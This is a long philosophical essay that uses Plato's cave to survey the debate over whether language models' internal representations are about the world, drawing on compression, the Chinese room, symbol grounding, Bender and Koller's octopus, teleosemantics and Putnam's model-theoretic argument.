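# Do language models' internal representations track the world or only its shadows? Plato's cave in the debate about model understanding

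## Plato's cave and what it is used to say about language models

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict how a piece of text continues. A model that learns from text alone has never encountered the things the text describes, but it can answer questions about them, often correctly. Training shapes a pattern of numbers inside the model until it predicts well. Philosophers, AI researchers and essayists disagree about how that pattern relates to the world, and many of them draw on Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners take shadows on a wall for the whole of reality. Some use it to argue that a language model has only a faint trace of a world it never encounters, and others to argue that such a trace can be enough to work out what the world is like.

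### The allegory

In Book VII of Plato's *Republic* (1930, in Paul Shorey's translation), Socrates asks Glaucon to picture people in an underground cave. Fetters have held their legs and necks since childhood, so they can see only the cave wall in front of them. A fire burns behind and above them, and between the fire and the prisoners runs a road with a low wall along it, like the screen over which puppeteers show their puppets. People walk behind the low wall carrying implements and wooden and stone figures of humans and animals. These objects stick up above it and cast shadows on the cave wall the prisoners face. Some of the carriers talk, and because the cave echoes, the prisoners suppose that the shadows are talking. The prisoners also have names for what they see. The Greek is uncertain here, but Shorey's note takes it to mean that the prisoners think their names belong to the shadows,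 while in fact the names apply to the objects behind them.

Someone then frees a prisoner and turns him towards the fire. The light hurts his eyes, and he thinks the shadows are more real than the things he now sees. Someone drags him up into daylight, where at first he can see only shadows. He then makes out reflections in water, the things themselves, the night sky and finally the sun. He remembers the cave and pities the people still in it.

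At 516c–d in the standard page numbering, Socrates describes a contest that most summaries leave out. The prisoners might give honours and prizes to whoever was quickest to make out the passing shadows and best at remembering which usually came earlier, later or together, and who was therefore best at guessing what would come next. The freed man would not want such a prize. If he went back down, he would lose the contest because his eyes had not adjusted to the dark, and the others would laugh at him. So a prisoner who has no idea what casts the shadows can beat a man who has seen the objects that cast them. Shorey thought the contest anticipated Hume's view of causation, on which we know only what regularly follows what. The contest is also quite a good description of how engineers train a language model.

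Scholars dispute what the shadows stand for. Socrates likens the cave to the region we know by sight, and the climb out of it to the soul's ascent to what only the intellect can grasp. The usual reading, which follows him closely, is that the prisoners are humanity, the cave is the everyday world, and outside it are the Forms, the perfect originals of which ordinary things are copies. Zamosc (2017), in *The Political Significance of Plato's Allegory of the Cave*, defends a minority view, which goes back to A. S. Ferguson in the 1920s, that the cave is human culture, something people contrive for their own purposes. Socrates says only that the prisoners are "like us", which may mean people like himself and Glaucon. If the prisoners were the whole of humanity, it would also be hard to say who the puppeteers are.

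Writers on AI mostly ignore this dispute over how to read the cave and keep only the image of objects casting shadows. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* points out the main change, which is that these writers put the ordinary physical world outside the cave, whereas Plato, on the usual reading, put it inside. The minority reading arguably suits language models well, because models learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes.

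### How prediction becomes compression

Training begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and giving each token a number. The model receives a sequence of these numbers and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is larger the lower the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It adjusts the model's parameters, of which there may be many billions, to make that penalty slightly smaller, and repeats the process with more text. No step labels the tokens with what they stand for.

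A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer encodes the input as a long list of numbers, or vector, called a latent representation or hidden state. Within one model, similar inputs tend to get similar vectors. Quanta Magazine gives the example of "dog", whose vector lies fairly close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry", and further from the one for "molasses". The model learns this arrangement during training, because words that appear in similar contexts require similar predictions.

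Predicting well also amounts to compressing, because nobody needs to store what they can predict. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of an hourly report on whether it is raining. Reporting every hour separately takes 24 symbols a day. Someone who has noticed that a cold front brings six hours of rain can send just the hour at which the rain starts, plus any exceptions.

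Arithmetic coding is a general method for compressing text using a model's predictions. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so A gets the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The method then divides that stretch using the model's predictions for the letter after A. The letter I has a probability of 0.6 and gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After the same step for the X and the last I, the remaining stretch is exactly as wide as the probability the model gave to the whole string, and a short binary code, 0101010, is enough to identify it. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text without loss.

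Arithmetic coding can use a language model's predictions to encode a text as a number within an interval. The better the model predicts the text, the wider the interval and the fewer digits are needed to specify it. Each token takes about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. The total over a text is the same quantity that training reduces. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text, even if no one uses it for that.

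Delétang and colleagues used language models to compress data. Llama 2, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. The larger Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, also beat specialised formats on greyscale image patches (43.4% against 58.5% for PNG) and recorded speech (16.4% against 30.3% for FLAC). However, neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other, and a good predictor can exploit that without any notion of what a photograph shows. The figures also leave out the size of the model, which the receiver needs too. A stricter measure adds the length of the model, L(M), to the length of the data given the model, L(D|M), and counts the result as compression only if the sum is less than the length of the raw data. By that measure, Llama 2 turned one gigabyte into about fourteen. A model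 of that size would achieve compression only on a far larger body of text.

None of this settles what a compressor has picked up on. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the question to ask about any compressor is "the structure of what?" They contrast two ways of shortening Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler reduced them to three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened them by rewriting them in shorthand. Both methods exploit real regularities, but Kepler's are in the heavens and the stenographer's are in the notation, and only Kepler's can be used to predict where Venus will be next month.

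Queloz and Beckmann report that Ilya Sutskever, one of the leading architects of today's models, confidently holds that text is a projection of the world and that predicting it really well requires recovering that world. On his view, to predict the culprit's name at the end of a detective story, a model needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives of the case. Queloz and Beckmann are more cautious. A model might compress text using word frequencies, grammar, or the things the text is about, and presumably it uses some of each. Grammar lies much deeper than word frequencies, but it is still a fact about language.

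### Who is in the cave, and what casts the shadows

The rival uses of Plato's story differ on exactly this point, though the shared imagery hides it.

In *Language is our latent space*, a March 2023 essay, Evans compares numbered tokens to the shadows and language to the puppets. The prisoners learn the patterns on the wall, but their understanding "remains purely mathematical", and they don't know that the puppets or the world beyond the cave exist. Evans rejects the conclusion that models are therefore stupid. He argues that people have packed much of what they know about the world into how they use words, so a map of language contains a distilled version of that knowledge. He still suspects that real understanding will need new architectures or new kinds of training.

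*LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave*, a post on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes how hard the prisoner's task is. It starts with a visitor who picks up a leaflet in Korean and can sound out some of the letters but doesn't know what any word means. A model is worse off, because the visitor at least knows that the leaflet probably concerns familiar things. The model gets 58, 2, 74, 578 and has to supply the next number. With enough material, it could learn that 34 ("I") often precedes 51 ("am"), or that 765 ("elephant") has something to do with 383 ("big"), but it would still have only relations among numbers. The post uses the cave to argue for giving models more senses, starting with images, which most models already accepted by then. It claims that a picture of an elephant makes the task much easier, not that the task is impossible with text alone.

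The philosopher Colin McGinn gives a stricter version of the cave in *Language and the Cave*, which is not about AI. He imagines beings who know only words. They know grammar and how words relate to each other, but not how any word relates to a thing. McGinn argues that people are different because they can look at an object as well as hear its name; there is "a window in the cave". A model trained only on text comes close to these imagined beings.

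Another retelling keeps people as the prisoners, with the shadows standing for what their senses show them, and puts the model in a second cave below. The model is blind and hears only the prisoners' conversation, and its one task is to guess the next syllable. It would still learn a good deal about the world above, because what people say depends on what they see. It would probably learn even more about the speakers, who are nearer. But the prisoners also talk about dragons and Middle Earth. The model can check such talk only against more talk, while the prisoners can also see that no dragon ever appears on the wall.

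Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) take the opposite side in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They compare the training data to the shadows and say that models are "recovering ever better representations of the actual world outside the cave". They treat images and texts as different projections of one reality, Z. A network that models either projection well enough has to capture something of Z, so networks trained on different data should grow alike, which researchers can test by comparing them. The team acknowledges that a projection can permanently lose information. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour. The reference to Plato is loose. According to segyges, in *some thoughts on the platonic representation*, one of the four researchers has said that the theory reminded them of the cave and that they did not mean to endorse Platonism wholesale. The representation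 of reality that the paper describes is a statistical model of how likely various events are to occur together.

### The blurry JPEG

Much of the suspicion that compression must distort a model's picture of the world goes back to "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published in the *New Yorker* in February 2023. The essay does not mention Plato's cave. A JPEG saves space by discarding detail from an image, and the program that displays it fills the gaps with plausible guesses. In Willison's (2023) summary of the essay, ChatGPT does the same with text and fills the gaps with grammatical sentences. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) sets out what is supposed to follow: the model does not store the words of its training text, so it cannot reproduce exact quotations. It rewords the material instead, and readers take this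 as a sign that it has understood. On Chiang's account, compression explains why the output looks new, and the model has no capacity to reason or understand.

Models reproduce some passages word for word, so the claim that a search for an exact quotation will always fail is too strong. Yetman cites evidence that larger models do this more often, especially with text that appears frequently in training. Yetman's main reply is that compression does not rule out representation. Many theories say that brains compress experience into a form that loses detail but is useful for prediction, so compression may be how a model comes to have representations.

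"Blurry" is also ambiguous, because a copy can be far from the text, which is the blur Chiang describes, or far from the facts behind the text. Arithmetic coding with a language model is lossless, since the code records whatever the model failed to predict, but Chiang is talking about the model alone, which does lose information. Kepler's laws are a very blurry copy of Brahe's tables, since nobody could recover a single night's reading from them, yet they describe the planets' motion more clearly than the tables did. Calling a language model a compression of its text therefore doesn't settle whether it has kept the facts without the wording or kept only the style of an encyclopaedia, which is the failure Chiang had in mind.

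### Three questions in one story

Plato's prisoners have a poor picture of the world, are wrong about what their own words refer to, and lack wisdom. Because the story combines these three problems, someone who proves that a language model has one of them can easily feel they have proved it has the others.

A street plan with no title, street names or scale could, when enlarged, fit a city perfectly without being a map of that city. It is a map of the city if a surveyor drew it there, but not if a novelist drew it for an invented town and the fit is a coincidence. If a developer had built a second town to the same layout, the plan would fit both equally well, and studying the plan alone would not show which of them it represented. An inaccurate map can also still be a map of a particular place. A bad old map of London is still a map of London, which is why one can call it wrong.

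A structure can therefore match something without being about it, or the reverse. What makes a structure about something is contested, and Yetman's answer depends partly on how the structure is used. A map of Toronto represents the streets for someone who can find their way by it. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing its owner does depends on that information. The corresponding worry about a language model is that its vectors might be arranged just as cities are arranged on the globe, and that this alone would not make any of them about Paris. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is a claim about accuracy, so it could be entirely true without answering McGinn's question about words and things.

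A third question is whether language models understand, and people disagree about the standard for understanding as well as the facts. Queloz and Beckmann set a fairly low standard. They hold that a system understands a domain if it has a model of the domain's structure that helps it predict and compress data from that domain, and that it understands more deeply as the model becomes more compact, more accurate and wider in scope. By that definition a language model certainly understands something, but it could be the world or the text. Yetman argues that language models have representations, but deliberately leaves open what they represent and whether having them amounts to understanding.

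Good performance alone does not settle the matter. Yetman illustrates this with a driver called Maha, whose partner asks her to collect the children from school on her way home. She has never driven there from where she is, but she arrives. She may have a map of the neighbourhood in her head, but she may equally have tried every road in turn, or taken every right turn in a town where that happens to work. Even with an excellent map, she could have failed if roadworks had closed the streets.

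## Arguments over whether text alone can carry meaning

Philosophers were arguing about whether symbols could mean anything on their own decades before language models could hold a conversation. Two arguments from that period, John Searle's Chinese room and Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, still come up often. Both involve someone who knows no Chinese. Searle thought that no program could give this person an understanding of Chinese symbols, but Harnad thought that connecting the symbols to what the person senses could.

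### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

Searle was responding to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Told that a man got a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could work out that he hadn't eaten it, although the story doesn't say so. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines doing the program's job by hand in Chinese, which he can't read. People pass him a story and some questions, and he follows rules, written in English, for choosing which Chinese shapes to send back. He gets so good at this that nobody outside the room can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he has no idea that any of it concerns hamburgers. The argument runs:

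1. In the room, Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He does not understand a word of Chinese.
3. So running a program, however good its answers, is not enough for understanding.

Critics replied that Searle is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered by imagining that he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A critic can say that the memorised rules form a second system in his head, which understands Chinese although he does not. Searle objects that the only reason to believe this is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are sufficient for understanding is the point in dispute. But he also assumes what is in dispute when he says that the second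 system would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", since his critics deny this. The story makes it very plausible that the man understands nothing, but leaves open whether anything else does. Because Searle assumes from the start that the program's answers are perfect, no test score could count against his argument.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes Harnad's 1990 version, in which a system has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never gets off this "merry-go-round". *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the harder case, in which the learner has no first language. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from a connection to things. Otherwise, as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him, the symbols' meaning is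 just "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He proposed to ground symbols in representations of how things look, sound or feel, and of the features that members of a category share.

Even if Harnad is right, a learner could get most of its words from other words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the regress of definitions stops once the learner already knows enough of the defining words, and examines how small that starting vocabulary could be. A large body of text also contains far more than a dictionary does, since it records what people say about rain, coconuts and bears on particular occasions as well as how they define them.

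### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) brought the argument to language models. Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. They represent this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. For example, "Open the window!" is a form, and the speaker's intent is to have the window opened.

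In their story, A and B, two English speakers, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

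O handles small talk well because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends B detailed instructions for building one. O couldn't build it, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to. But it has noticed that B tended to say "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so it sends that reply. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller say O would fail the Turing test at this point if A survived long enough to notice.

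The argument beneath the story has a step that is easy to miss:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and communicative intents, which lie outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contains only forms.
3. A learner who sees only the forms cannot work out what they are related to.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two statements without the third, and most replies attack the first or the third. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language technology researchers surveyed in 2022 thought a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

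Bender and Koller also predict, separately from their claim about meaning, that O's use of language will eventually diverge from that of someone who understands it. When they described the bear and the sticks to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots answer this sort of question sensibly. That counts against the prediction, though less than it might, because developers now also train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code. Bender and Koller argued that O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people constantly have new things to say. A learner that generalises wouldn't need to memorise every pair.

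### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that a word gets its meaning from the things it picks out. "Justice" picks out no object, and people can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" even though none exists. Their best example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of clear glass, or be larger than a house if it were meant for very large packages. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so the stamps themselves can't fix the concept. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards came into use, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them.

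On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, and reference is one optional part of it. O has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Piantadosi and Hill compare O to people who don't know that water is H₂O. Such people couldn't identify water by its chemistry, but the word still means something to them.

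The stamp example shows that objects alone don't determine the concept, but not that a whole network of concepts could do without objects, which is what Harnad denied. "Payment", "letter" and "delivery" might each depend on the others while the group as a whole still needs some connection to the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inference-based theories of meaning must include links to perception and action, such as when seeing a cat leads someone to say "this is a cat".

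Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, develop the argument with the word "and", which should be the easiest case for conceptual role. "A and B" is true when A and B are both true, and false otherwise. An electrical AND-gate follows the same table, with high voltage in place of true and low voltage in place of false, so the pattern fits logic and wiring equally well. They conclude that a model's "and" means conjunction only if the sentences on either side of it already mean something.

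Piantadosi and Hill also reply to the claim that a learner can't get from forms to what lies behind them. They argue that scientists can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. Similarly, human thought produced text, so text contains clues to how thoughts relate. They also cite a 1980 result by Packard and colleagues, who showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. Bender and Koller call the islanders' messages a projection of the islanders' intents, so the two sides disagree about whether a learner can reverse the projection. The 1980 result shows only that intuition is a poor guide to what can be recovered.

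### Matching words to the world

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard makes the bolder claim that the arrangement of words in a model matches the arrangement of things. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, quote his explanation that people use words together when the things they refer to occur together. Someone describing a hiking trip, for example, will probably mention a mountain, a trail or camping. Bender and Koller had already warned that words and things can be distributed differently. They gave the example of four-legged dogs, presumably because writers seldom mention that a dog has four legs.

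Ramidi and Scharp apply Søgaard's idea to the octopus. Suppose O had a camera. It could arrange its pictures by similarity, do the same with the islanders' words, and try to align the two arrangements. If it succeeded, it could work out which words went with which pictures without any labelled examples. Bender and Koller had considered almost this case, imagining a model trained on English text and an unconnected pile of photographs. They thought it plainly unfair to ask such a model which part of a photograph was "cute". But researchers have since had some success with unlabelled matching. In one experiment that Ramidi and Scharp describe, Schnaus and colleagues sorted images into ten categories this way and got 51.1% right, where guessing would get 10%. This is evidence against the claim that form gives a learner no route to things, but it doesn't show that text alone is enough, since the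 method also needs pictures.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue the other side with a thought experiment. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with exactly the same parameters as one trained on English, so nothing in the model could depend on which language the texts were in. The inference is sound, but a language like English* would be hard to construct. If "mountain" meant teapot, people would have to write about teapots exactly as English speakers write about mountains, and "trail", "climb" and "snow" would all have to change their meanings to fit. Søgaard argues that the real world contains few such substitutes. Text could therefore sharply narrow down what words refer to without ever ruling out a second world with the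 same pattern.

### What a learner can prove from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) analyzed part of the dispute mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They started from another of Bender and Koller's examples, in which a model trains on all the Java code on the website GitHub and then has to run a program. Critics had pointed out that published code includes unit tests, short checks such as "x = 3; assert x == 3". Programmers write checks they expect to pass, so each one gives some evidence of what the code does.

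Merrill and colleagues asked how far such clues could take a perfect learner. They gave it an "assertion oracle", which answers any question of the form "do these two expressions have the same value in this context?" If ⟦e | κ⟧ stands for the value of expression e in context κ, the oracle returns 1 when ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ and 0 otherwise. The learner has two parts. The first, μ, can consult the oracle and has to turn each expression into an internal representation. The second, δ, can't consult the oracle and has to decide from two representations, plus the context, whether the expressions are equal. The learner "emulates" meaning if, for all contexts and all expressions valid in them,

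⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) answers yes.

The same μ and δ must work for every language in a given class, because the learner doesn't know in advance which one it faces.

Emulation is provably possible for languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and asks the oracle whether each has the same value as the target expression. It stops at the first that does and stores that string's position in the order. For both "2+6" and "5+3" it would stop at "8", so it would store the same position for both. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the target expression itself.

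Variables can make emulation impossible. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of programs that check whether n is less than M and print the result. The value of n varies between programs, while M is a fixed number, possibly infinite, that the learner isn't given. The learner must determine when the result of the check equals "True", using only finitely many queries. Suppose the largest n it queries is 1000. Every answer it has received fits both an infinite M and M = 1001. These two languages give different results at n = 1001, so whatever the learner has stored will be wrong for one of them.

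This result relies on a definition that allows no errors across infinitely many contexts, so it doesn't prove that language models can't understand. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M with very few questions by repeatedly halving the range. If n is unlimited, someone who could run the programs would be no better off, because each run also tests only one n. The obstacle in that case is finite evidence, which contact with the world doesn't remove. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder, partly because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on what is in front of the speaker. Another of their results may be closer to the case of web text. If the oracle pools many writers with different beliefs and answers yes whenever any of them would treat two expressions as equal, even infinitely many answers can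 fail to settle whether the expressions match in meaning.

The positive result is also limited. A successful learner assigns the same number to "2+6" and "5+3", which correctly records that they are equal, but the proof does not show that this number represents a quantity.

### Thinking without senses

Another common argument concerns thought in general. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, an address he gave in January 2023, sets it out as follows:

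1. Language models lack senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers denies that thought requires senses. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has no mental images and has never been able to sense anything. The closest historical example is Avicenna's floating man, from the eleventh century, who comes into existence in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart. He feels nothing but would still affirm that he exists. Because he has senses that he isn't using, Chalmers prefers to start with a being that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being is conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what is conceivable is possible unless something rules it out. Psychologists might rule it out by showing that all concepts are built from sensory ones. In his reading,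 the evidence supports this for concepts such as red but counts against it for abstract domains such as mathematics.

A pure thinker could also think about logic, causes and itself, and could form hypotheses about the structure of the outside world. It could not fully grasp red, and arguably could not think about Barack Obama, since nothing would connect it to him. Chalmers then adds language, which makes the thinker much more like a language model. He argues that this thinker could think about Obama because the name reached it through a chain of speakers that began with Obama himself. Its concept of red would still be incomplete.

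The step from conceivable to possible is controversial, but the arithmetic example is persuasive without relying much on it. The example refutes a fairly narrow claim. Chalmers says explicitly that he has not argued that language models think. His pure thinker also starts with its concepts already in place, whereas Bender and Koller were asking how a learner could acquire them. One could accept everything Chalmers says about prime numbers and still doubt that an octopus could acquire the concept of a coconut by reading telegrams.

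### What images and actions change

Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained purely to predict strings. They accept that a model could conceivably learn meaning from data that connects language to something else, so the argument is much weaker against models also trained on captioned images or the outcomes of actions. The case of English* weakens too, because photographs captioned "mountain" in English* would show teapots. But some of their own evidence suggests that pictures may not be enough. They cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and argue that children need to interact with people who are attending to the same things.

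Harnad asked for a sensory connection, and a camera is at least the right kind of thing to provide one. It is less clear whether an image file counts as a sense, because the model receives a sequence of numbers whether the input is an image or text. Chalmers asks why a model that gets the image should have sensory concepts if a model that gets the same data as text does not. He leaves the question open, but leans towards saying that the text-only model might have them too.

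In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, an essay in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel argues that adding images is the wrong way to make up for the limits of text. In his example, people reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges are. A model could instead reject it by learning an enormous number of very specific grammatical rules about which nouns can go inside which, and Spiegel suspects that language models do something like this. He argues that joining separately trained image and text components wouldn't help much, because much of what each component has learned stays in the part that handles its own kind of data. He thinks AI needs to learn by interacting with an environment. His objection is to a particular way of building models, and a different design could meet it.

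None of this affects Searle's argument. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that, for him, cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese". *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) reports his reply that a computer placed inside a robot is still a Chinese room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his target is functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role and not because of what it is made of. A functionalist will reject Searle's conclusion even for some programs without cameras, and a better training set will not persuade anyone who shares his view.

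Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument also applies, at least in part, to models given images as well as text. They hold that words have meaning only when someone produces them with suitable intentions, and that language models have none. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", what she has said depends on whether she meant the animal or the sports equipment. Borrowing a word from other people also requires an intention. In an example they take from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using the name to talk about the emperor.

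Their case that models lack such intentions is weaker. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning is relevant. That is true of the vector the token starts with, but later layers adjust it to the surrounding words, so "bat" in a text about cricket and "bat" in a text about caves end up with different representations. They also argue that, because training rewards only predicting tokens, any beliefs a model has must be about tokens. Piantadosi and Hill deny that anyone can infer what a system's internal states mean from its training objective. The argument about training would also imply that people can have beliefs only about reproduction, since that is all natural selection rewards.

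## What would make an internal state about the world

A word means something partly because people use it to say things. Nobody uses the firing of a neuron to say anything, but some patterns of firing still seem to be about dogs. Philosophers use the word "content" for what an internal state is about, and a state's content determines what would make it correct. A state with the content "there is a dog here" is correct if there is a dog and mistaken if there isn't. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what gives brain states their content, and most of their theories also apply to the vectors inside a language model.

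### Dogs, and horses in poor light

The simplest theory of what an internal state is about, that it is about whatever causes it, can't be right because it would make every error correct. Jerry Fodor explained this problem in 1987, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) has since raised it against claims about neural networks. Suppose that a certain pattern of activity occurs in someone's brain whenever they see a dog, and that on a dark evening a horse causes the same pattern. We would naturally say that the person has mistaken the horse for a dog. But if the pattern is about whatever causes it, its content is "dog, or horse in poor light", which correctly describes the animal, so the person hasn't made a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

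Looking for a better correlation makes the problem worse, because the best one picks out the wrong content. When the pattern occurs, the animal present is usually a dog, but it is always either a dog or a horse in poor light.

An internal state can also correlate with several links in the chain of its causes. Light bounces off the dog and forms an image on the retina before the brain responds, so the pattern in the brain correlates with the light and the image as well as with the dog. The chain is longer for a language model. Suppose one of its internal states becomes active in texts about Paris. The city affected people, who formed beliefs and wrote them down, and a program split their writing into tokens. The state correlates with the city, the beliefs and the tokens, and perhaps also with the town of Paris in Texas. It might not be about any of them, because one thing can correlate with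 another without being about it, as smoke does with fire.

### Content from function

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske answered in the 1980s that a state's content depends on what the state is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped past animals with hearts to survive. A heart therefore malfunctions if it doesn't pump, but not if it is silent. On this view, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, or of helping the animal respond to. If the dog pattern became established because it helped animals deal with dogs, then it is about dogs, and it malfunctions when a horse sets it off at dusk. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a real case in which an optical illusion, the Kanizsa triangle, can make neurons in the visual cortex that have the function of detecting edges fire where there is no edge.

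A state's function doesn't always settle what the state is about. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are nearly always flies. Millikan takes the frog's internal state to be about food, because snapping helps the frog only if food is there. Karen Neander takes it to be about small, dark, moving things, because those are what the frog's eyes can detect. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, its state is mistaken on Millikan's account and correct on Neander's. Natural selection alone can't settle which account is right, since it favored detecting small, dark, moving things and catching food together.

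Donald Davidson raised the best-known objection in 1987. In his thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. The copy, Swampman, would talk about dogs as fluently as the original does. But his brain states have no history of selection, so on the classical version of the theory they have no functions and are about nothing. Many people find this conclusion hard to accept. It also matters for AI, because language models have no evolutionary history either.

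Nicholas Shea partly accepts the objection. He agrees that when Swampman first appears, nothing determines what his states are about. But once Swampman acts and learns from the results, the states that guided his successful actions become established because of that success, and Shea holds that this is enough to give them content. Learning can therefore give states content, as evolution does in the frog. If Shea is right, a neural network's states can have content without an evolutionary history, and what they are about depends on which successes its training rewarded.

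### Why matching structure is not enough

Another approach is to look at how thousands of states relate to each other instead of at each state alone. Perhaps a model's vectors for cities are about cities because the vectors are arranged as the cities are. Bertrand Russell similarly argued in 1927 that people can know only the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that knowing only the world's structure would mean knowing almost nothing about it.

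A small case is enough to see why. Suppose a model contains three vectors, *a*, *b* and *c*, and that along some direction *a* lies above *b* and *b* lies above *c*. A researcher notices that this matches the north–south order of Edinburgh, London and Paris. Now take any other three objects, say a teapot, the moon and Napoleon's hat. Pair *a* with the teapot, *b* with the moon and *c* with the hat. In logic, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so the following counts as a relation:

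S = {(teapot, moon), (moon, hat), (teapot, hat)}

S holds between two of these objects exactly when "lies above" holds between the matching vectors, so the vectors have the same structure as the teapot, the moon and the hat under S. A relation like this exists for any three objects. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and the 2⁹ = 512 possible relations include every pattern three things could form. Claiming that the world contains three things related in this way therefore adds nothing to claiming that it contains three things. The same is true of a million vectors and a million things. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

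Hilary Putnam reached a related result around 1980, known as the model-theoretic argument. Newman's argument concerns a structure with no names attached, whereas Putnam allowed someone to have a whole language and to say only true things in it. He argued that this still would not settle what the words refer to. Let "Edinburgh" refer to London, "London" to Paris and "Paris" to Edinburgh, and let "is north of" stand for this set:

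{(London, Paris), (Paris, Edinburgh), (London, Edinburgh)}

"Edinburgh is north of London" now means that the pair (London, Paris) belongs to the set, which it does. "Paris is north of London" is still false, because (Edinburgh, Paris) doesn't belong to the set. In general, if π is any reshuffling of the objects, each name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and each relation R becomes the set of pairs (π(x), π(y)) for each (x, y) in R. The new pair is in the new set exactly when the old pair was in the old one, so every sentence keeps its truth value. Putnam's example was "a cat is on a mat", which he reinterpreted so that "cat" referred to cherries and "mat" to trees.

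On this argument, then, even a model that answered every geography question correctly might not be answering about geography. Putnam's method also offers a way to build English*, the language Hattiangadi and Schoubye invented. English* seemed hard to build because so many words would have to change their meanings together, and Putnam's reshuffling changes them all at once. But most of the resulting meanings are sets that no community would ever have reason to talk about.

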